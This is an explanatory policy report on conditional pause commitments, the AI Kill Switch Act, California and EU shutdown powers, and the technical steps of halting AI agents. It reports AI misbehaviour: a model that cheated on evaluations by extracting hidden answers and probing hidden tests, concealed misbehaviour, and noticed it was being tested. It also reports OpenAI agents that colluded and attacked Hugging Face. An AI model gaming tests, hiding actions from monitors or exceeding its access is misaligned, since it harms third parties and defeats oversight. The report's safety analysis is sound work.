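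Outside review only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right that they could speed up other developers, a rate trigger needs an observer who can see the evidence and declare the trigger met without publishing that evidence.

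The remaining option is to make a missing safety case the trigger, so that work stops unless the developer produces one that a reviewer accepts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This trigger shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and it can take effect earliest because no sign of danger has to appear first. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes some of the evidence such a case might need, including evidence on whether a developer's internal AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

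Developers can game a safety case by selecting favourable evidence or finding a lenient reviewer, but a demanding reviewer could stop work too readily. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Under a rule that requires a halt when there is no adequate safety case, that review would have stopped the work, although a weak argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Karnofsky also thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out dangerous capabilities entirely. If he is right, a reviewer who insisted on certainty would turn the conditional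 commitment into an immediate pause.

### False alarms and misses

A test will sometimes give the wrong result by chance. Suppose each of the forty volunteers in the hospital example has a 5% chance of success with a safe model and a 20% chance with a dangerous one, and five or more successes trigger a halt. The test would then flag the safe model about 5% of the time and pass the dangerous one about 8% of the time. If the laboratory tested the same safe model every three months for five years, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be about 63%.

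Suppose regulators test twenty models, of which two are dangerous, using a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. They should expect 1.8 correct halts (90% of two), 0.9 mistaken halts (5% of eighteen) and 0.2 misses. A third of the halts would be mistaken, despite the test's 5% error rate on safe models. If only one of the twenty models were dangerous, slightly more than half the halts would be mistaken.

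Regulators can change the balance by moving the threshold. The middle row of this table shows the test just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Evidence needed to halt | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Correct halts | Mistaken halts | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 99% | 20% | 1.98 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
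| Strong | 70% | 1% | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

Halting on weak rather than moderate evidence prevents 0.18 misses and adds 2.7 mistaken halts, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a mistaken halt. Halting on moderate evidence is better than waiting for strong evidence if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a mistaken halt.

Growing dependence changes that ratio. In the earlier model, a halt averts a harm of 100 and causes a loss of 20 in the first year. A mistaken halt therefore loses 20, while a miss leaves society 80 worse off than halting would have. Because a miss is four times as bad, moderate evidence is the best standard. In the second year, a halt causes a loss of 40, so a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a mistaken halt, and regulators should wait for strong evidence. Unless the potential harm grows too, growing dependence gives honest regulators a reason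 to raise the threshold. Anyone who dislikes halts can make the same argument, and outsiders will struggle to tell them from honest regulators.

Requiring a model to fail the test twice before ordering a full halt would reduce the number of mistaken halts. If errors were independent, on average only 0.045 of the eighteen safe models would fail the moderate test twice. But an average of 0.38 of the two dangerous models would pass at least once, nearly double the number missed with a single test. Errors often aren't independent, though, because a badly designed task will mislead the testers both times.

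### What current tests can measure

The example assumes that testers know their error rates, which they often don't. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

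When METR counted attempts in which GPT-5.6 cheated as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If a commitment had required a halt at 40 hours, whether it applied would have depended on how METR scored these attempts. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

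Long tasks are also scarce. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but it is a judgement, and the commitment would have to specify who makes it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

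Models may also notice that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary work could behave better during the test. Good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This matters more for tests of honesty or obedience than for tests of a capability the model has every incentive to show, such as solving a hard problem. Testers can make tests more realistic or examine records of ordinary use, but outside evaluators usually lack the access to internal systems needed to examine those records.

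### Whether models have already crossed sensible triggers

Some critics think the time for choosing triggers has passed. They suggest that a cautious person in 2020 would have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have put them in place. They don't think borderline cases weaken the argument, because a pause is meant to begin when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

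The usual reply is that early triggers were too vague or too low. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so it would probably have met the trigger in the imagined 2020 promise. But METR thought current models' limited capabilities were a more important barrier to catastrophe than their good behaviour. A better trigger would have required both deception and the ability to cause great harm with it. The critics also benefit from hindsight, since anyone writing the 2020 promise today knows what models went on to do and can choose the trigger accordingly.

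That reply doesn't work as well against a threshold that a company wrote for itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that days before Anthropic's announcement, Ajeya Cotra of METR judged from her colleagues' findings that the company had probably already crossed its acceleration threshold. Still, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, while finding it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which is a good reason to prepare, and the halt can depend on a separate, higher trigger. But if nobody writes down the higher trigger until a model has crossed the lower one, the critics have good reason to expect the company to keep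 raising it.

An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, favours a law that makes companies write their own commitments and keep them. Its author thinks people know too little to put particular triggers into law, but also worries that legislators may be too late if they wait until a model crosses a tripwire and then spend two years on a bill. Such a law would still need a rule about revisions. It could let a company propose a new threshold at any time but keep the old one in force until an outside body approves the change, so that the company can't escape a halt by rewriting a test its model has just failed.

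### When work may resume

Many proposals describe the trigger in detail but don't specify when work can restart. Karnofsky's weapons commitment does better than most, because work can resume once attackers reliably fail to extract the advice and the weights are secure. But even a clear condition can be easy to game. At the success rates above, a model that remains dangerous has about an 8% chance of passing the hospital test once and a 0.6% chance of passing it twice, which is why the agreement requires two passes. If one pass were enough and the company could take the test ten times, the model would have a 55% chance of passing at least once. The company should therefore have to change something between attempts and report every failure.

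If the rate of progress triggers a halt, the condition for restarting has to concern preparation rather than that rate. Stopping training brings measured progress close to zero, so a company would satisfy a rate condition just by halting, and could then resume at the old speed. For automated AI research, Karnofsky suggests security strong enough to resist state espionage, a plan for preventing and detecting models that seek power against their makers' wishes, and possibly international coordination. A company can't achieve international coordination by itself, so a halt that depended on it might continue for years. Requiring agreement among safety researchers, as the critics propose, has a similar drawback unless the commitment names the researchers and says how many must agree.

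After an incident, the obvious condition for restarting is that the developer explains the cause, fixes it and shows that the failure doesn't recur in the same circumstances. With a trained model the cause may remain unclear, so a limited restart, for instance without internet access, may be more realistic. The restart condition is simplest when the halt was triggered by a missing safety case, because the developer only has to supply it.

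Somebody must also decide what happens if the evidence stays ambiguous. A halt that expires on a fixed date can't continue through neglect, but a developer can wait it out without fixing anything. If the halt instead lasts until the developer proves its case, the developer has a strong reason to do the work, but customers may lose a useful service because of a false alarm. The better default probably depends on what is halted. A service halt might expire unless a reviewer renews it every thirty days, while a training halt, which disrupts customers less, could reasonably last until the developer has met the condition.

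## Legal authority to order a halt

In the hospital example, the head of the laboratory can order a halt because the company signed an agreement giving her that power. A company that has signed no such agreement, or that ignores the one it signed, will halt only if somebody has the legal authority to force it to. No federal law written for AI gives anyone in the United States that authority. In June 2026 the government forced two frontier models out of service anyway, apparently using a law written for other purposes.

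### The June 2026 order

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

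The government did not publicly state a legal basis at the time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on export controls. These rules let the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

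It is unclear whether export controls apply. A customer who uses a model over the internet sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, so the model weights never leave the company. Export controls haven't traditionally covered this kind of foreign use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it. The Commerce Department could argue instead that certain answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. To justify cutting off all foreign users, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had got around the filters in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities.

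Anthropic negotiated rather than challenging the order in court. The government let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The restart condition therefore depended on what the two sides could agree on in eighteen days. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue. Legion has staff in Canada and said that losing access had significantly affected its business.

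Export controls are a poor way to halt a dangerous model, because they depend on who is using it. Both models became unavailable worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can sort users next time, the same order would leave every American with full access, including any who wanted to build a weapon. It would also shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might need some of them to fix the problem.

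### Emergency statutes and voluntary agreements

The president has broader emergency powers, but none fits an AI model well. The National Emergencies Act mostly sets a procedure. The president must name the other laws he intends to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he continues it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

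A president could cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to order a halt. The Act grants sweeping control over economic transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, and until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an emergency that relied on it. But the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, so a president could more easily use the Act to stop a foreign company from buying access to an American model than an American company from running one.

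The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observes that Congress designed the Act's powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and that they are a poor fit for a dispute about AI safety. They mainly help a government get things made, whereas a halt requires a company to stop. The Biden administration used the Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, and such reports could help officials learn that the condition for a pause had been met. Most of the Act's authorities were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

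The government has also asked companies to cooperate. An executive order of June 2, 2026, invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of review before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, since Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and received the export order anyway. The White House Accord of September 2026 between the government and leading AI companies is also voluntary. Neither document lets an official order a halt. A company that refused to stop would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps another ad hoc letter from the government.

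### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a halt. It is meant to replace a makeshift arrangement in which, according to their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

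The Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices. It would cover a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company could be one that builds its product on somebody else's model. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

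Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. With an earlier version that can still type up records, the three hundred hospitals would face an inconvenience instead of a crisis.

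Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident", and companies would have to report one within 15 days of learning about it:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
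- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission. The Act calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, he may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of it, up to a full shutdown. He must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

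A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey it in the meantime. He has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order if it files within 60 days. The Act doesn't specify whether the court may suspend the order while it considers the case, though federal courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's decision during review. Customers get no such procedure, so a hospital that lost its records system would have to find another way to sue, as Legion did.

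The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, when the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post and the party won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Democrats alone would fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as a "conspiracy".

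### When the Secretary could act

The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident "has occurred". Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury, so the Secretary could act on a model that escapes control before anyone was hurt, for example if a model in ordinary use disabled the software monitoring it.

The requirement is a serious weakness when a model helps people do harm. Suppose the hospitals' model guides seven of forty volunteers through the imitation virus work in a structured test. The Act excludes such tests, so the Secretary could order nothing. If a terrorist then followed the same advice and killed ten people, the advice would probably count as unintended conduct that caused deaths, and only then could the Secretary act. The bill refers to credible risk only in the part about which abilities companies must maintain, although one supporter says in the sponsors'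 press release that it would let the government act when a deployed model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The simplest repair would be to let the Secretary act on a credible risk if an independent test or comparable evidence supports it.

It is also doubtful that the Act would have covered the two episodes its sponsors cite. Sacks says that in June a partner company demonstrated a way around Fable 5's filters. That demonstration was probably testing, which the Act excludes, and it caused no deaths. The other episode was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It began in an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue this case either way. The Act defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent attacking another company is no longer in one. But the Act also excludes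 "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could fix this by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test.

The revenue requirement has a similar flaw. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, the Act would not cover the newest and most capable models for months, since a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of a company's large models together, this problem disappears. The $100 million threshold could also exclude models as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices halved, a system already developed with $150 million of computing power would be valued at $75 million and might fall outside the Act. The Secretary could correct both problems in his yearly update, but a Secretary who disliked the law could choose not to.

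The Act mainly gives the Secretary power to order service halts. Every action it lists concerns a model that is already running. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary might also try to stop a training run, but the company could reply that Congress never mentioned training. A company that kept its best model for its own research could argue that the Act doesn't cover that model, because nobody outside the company can use it.

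The Act doesn't specify how long an order lasts, what the company must show to resume service, or who bears the losses. An order would continue until the Secretary lifted it, so the next halt might also end in private bargaining. If a company accepted an order and spent three months fixing the fault, it might then believe the danger had passed, but the 60-day period for challenging the order in court would be over. The Act also sets no standard for the Secretary to judge the repair. Requiring the order to be renewed every 30 days would help, if the company could challenge each renewal in court.

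The Act also says only that the Secretary "may" act, so he could do nothing even after a plain case of sabotage. It would give him the authority that a conditional pause commitment needs, but would not commit him to using it. Congress could go further by requiring at least a temporary restriction after certain incidents, unless the Secretary publishes his reasons for not imposing one.

### What disobedience would cost

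A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The table compares the larger fine with the revenue a company would lose if an order stopped all its AI business.

| Annual AI revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 billion | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
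| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |
| $70 billion | $192 million | 10% |
| $81 billion | $222 million | 9% |

The fine is nearly fifteen times daily revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, but about a tenth of daily revenue for a company with a run rate of $70 billion, the higher of the leaked figures for OpenAI. It is weakest against the companies with the most customers and, usually, the most capable models. In the earlier model of a promise, where a halt always cost 40% of revenue, a penalty of 10% would already have been too small by the fourth year.

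Few orders would stop a company's whole business. The June order affected two of Anthropic's models, and many customers could presumably have switched to an older one. If a halt put less than $20 million of profit a day at risk, the maximum fine would exceed the loss. But the Secretary must hold a hearing before imposing a fine and must consider the company's good faith, so the actual fine could be well below the maximum. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who would pay a daily fine as a business expense may be much less willing to defy a judge.

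### California's proposals

California came close to having a law of this kind two years earlier, in 2024, when the California Legislature passed *SB 1047*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability to shut a model down before they began training it, and its definition of a full shutdown included stopping training. It would also have prohibited developers from offering a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", even if no incident had occurred.

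Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, he agreed that the state needed safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025 that the opportunity to set effective rules might not stay open indefinitely, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The law he signed that year, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not give the state power to stop a model.

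Newsom returned to the idea after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch and some of the outside checks he had vetoed. The incidents had created another chance to commit, although commercial pressure had not eased, since AI companies had far more customers than in 2024.

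The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. It recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the developer would be responsible first for containing a fault. The state would step in only if there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. The article adds that a complete shutdown should be a last resort and that an order would stay in force while a court heard the company's appeal.

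Under this plan, the state could order a halt when danger was imminent, without waiting for ten deaths. Companies would also have to work with their cloud providers to prepare containment protocols for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent experts would test these protocols regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. If an agent can attack another company over a weekend, the shorter deadline could determine whether a halt order comes in time to help.

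The report also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. This would help the state apply triggers based on the rate of progress, which depend on data held inside the company. The cap could partly substitute for a training halt, which the federal bill barely provides for. But the state would need to define automated research so that a company couldn't avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step.

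All of this is a recommendation. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with them to turn the proposals into law. Congress may limit what the state can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might then keep its power to order a shutdown but lose much of the information it needs to use it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft the Act grew out of would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, and that this ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. On November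 19, one of the Act's sponsors published a summary under which stricter state laws would stand, but no bill text had followed a week later.

### Powers in Europe and Britain

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model, including a frontier model, restrict access to it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although these are formally requests, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a provider that ignores one. It doesn't have to prove that an incident has occurred. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

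Under the article, the Commission's AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. This might make a conditional commitment enforceable, such as a company's promise to withdraw a model after a certain test result, although the AI Office would first need a concern that justified opening the dialogue.

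The power extends only to the European market. A company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep serving the rest of the world, and Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run elsewhere. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, the fine lags far behind the revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 would be about $138 million, or roughly fifteen hours of revenue at its October run rate.

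Britain has no comparable law for AI, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations prohibiting specified activities if an emergency that threatens serious harm has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Parliament wrote the law for floods, epidemics and attacks, so a British court might be reluctant to accept that a worrying test result is an emergency. But the law lets ministers act before an emergency occurs and limits how long the regulations last, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident to have occurred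 already and sets no time limit.

### Objections to a shutdown power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The federal bill names the official, and it defines what he may shut off clearly for models in use but poorly for training. It is weakest on when he may act. An incident occurs whenever a model hides any "action" from a monitor, however trivial, or pursues any unintended goal outside a test. Large models do unintended things often enough that a Secretary who wanted an incident could probably find one at most leading companies. Requiring a proportionate response limits what he can do about a trivial incident, but a severity threshold for every kind of incident would be a better safeguard.

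Vague triggers are more worrying if officials might misuse them. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a government kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for an emergency switch for the internet, partly because of fears about free speech.

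Anthropic's experience in 2026 illustrates the concern. Early that year, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. A federal judge temporarily blocked that designation on March 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). When the export order followed in June, the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. These events don't prove that the June order was a punishment. The weakness in Fable 5's filters may have been as serious as officials said, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

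The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on what happened in June in some respects. The Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. The March injunction shows that a judge can restrain the government before a case is decided. But the Act sets no deadline for the report to Congress, and it shields non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn little. After an incident, the Secretary could also order the company to suspend accounts he identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. This creates a new risk that an official could use a real incident to cut off a critic who is a customer of the company. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the customer would have no right under the Act to challenge it. Congress could reduce this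 danger by limiting such suspensions to accounts connected with the incident.

An independent technical finding would be a stronger protection. Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he wanted mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Waiting for an assessment would delay a halt. A compromise would let the Secretary halt a model for 72 hours on his own judgement, and for longer only if an independent assessor agreed that the danger was real.

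The assessor must also be independent of the company. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The California report suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Assigning auditors would reduce pressure from companies but increase the state's influence, so it would be an improvement only if the officials who assign them are themselves hard to pressure.

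Officials may also fail to order a halt when they should. A government that sees AI as a race with China, or that depends on AI companies for growth, may ignore a clear trigger. Court review and limits on the Secretary's power don't address this risk, but giving a second authority the power to order a halt would reduce it. Suppose federal and state officials would each act in 60% of real emergencies and each wrongly order a halt in 5% of false alarms. If their decisions were independent, at least one of them would act in 84% of real emergencies, and at least one would order a mistaken halt in nearly 10% of false alarms. Whether the added protection justifies the extra mistaken halts depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to halt needlessly. Anyone who wants Congress to forbid state shutdown powers should explain why a single authority would be reliable enough.

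Thierer's other main objection is that regulation creates "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would do only what the government requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This is a fair criticism of rules that certify a product, because customers then stop asking questions. It applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to be able to stop a model and doesn't declare any model safe. California's plan is more open to the criticism because it has state standards and licensed auditors. Regularly revising the standards and publishing how far each company exceeds them would help. The objection also depends on companies otherwise competing to be safer, which market pressure may prevent.

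Thierer also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about an attack that lasts hours, especially if the company has 15 days to report it. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown could still help, because the company can use the shutdown without waiting for an order. Reason's article also says the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but the sponsors' text is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

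Critics and supporters also disagree about what a shutdown power would do to American companies. Thierer fears that it would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, whom American law doesn't govern. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects it to help them, because customers will trust agents that their developer can monitor and stop. Both could be right about different customers. A hospital may prefer a supplier with a reliable off switch, but after June a foreign company has reason to worry about who can order the supplier to use it. HSF Kramer now advises businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. A published trigger, an expiry date and a right of appeal for customers would make that risk easier to plan for, though they wouldn't remove it.

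## Keeping a shutdown technically and practically possible

Anthropic carried out the June order within hours, but this halt was unusually easy. The company had never published the weights of either model, and both models were only three days old. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so customers could use those instead. A halt would be harder if hospitals had relied on the model for a year, if it was running agents inside other companies' systems, or if people had already downloaded it.

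### The steps of a service halt

In the hospital example, the laboratory detects the danger, its head decides, and the company has 72 hours to act. There is far less time to stop an agent that is breaking into another company's computers, and often only the agent's developer can see what it is doing. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. They advise monitoring the model, the software around it and the network, and keeping agents away from the monitors and logs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that can edit the logs can hide the reason for a halt. The decision may also come too late if the only person with authority is asleep. The agencies therefore recommend stopping the affected agents automatically and letting the company's leaders decide whether to restart them.

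Next, somebody has to stop the model answering new requests, which the developer can do for any model it runs itself. *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has built for this in its research infrastructure. Before a model produces output for a research job, the software running it requests permission from Control Room. Once a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, it denies permission, and output ends within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. Output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. That is sensible for research, but if a service that three hundred hospitals use had the same design, a fault in the switch would cause an unplanned halt.

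Agents that are already running are harder to stop. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Control Room cuts off the model but leaves the job's code running, so a program the agent has already launched might carry on without it. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Somebody has to withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, then trace what it did, and much of this work falls to the customer. A hospital, for example, controls the agent's login to its records system, and the developer may not know the login exists.

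Agents may also work together without permission. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping only the agent that set off the alarm would have left the others running.

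If the software controls fail, the data centre's operator can disconnect the machines or power them down. The operator is often a cloud provider, which needs to know in advance which machines to stop and whose instruction to accept. Governments would find it much harder to carry out a shutdown themselves. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a runaway system's power quickly. Officials might not know where the hardware was, and backup generators or batteries could keep it running. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If the companies refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court.

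Before anyone rebuilds the affected systems, the company needs to save the model weights, the logs and a record of what the agents tried to do. Without these, it may never find the cause, and it can't meet a restart condition that requires showing the fault is gone. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. The saved weights are still dangerous if stolen, so the company should keep them on machines that no customer or agent can reach.

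The developer must also tell customers what is happening. Mills reports that when Fable 5 became unavailable in June, developers found automated work stopped mid-task. An hour's warning would let agents save their work, and would do little harm if the danger was that the model might eventually help somebody build a weapon. During a cyberattack, an hour might be far too long. A commitment can set a slow shutdown procedure for the first kind of trigger and an immediate one for the second.

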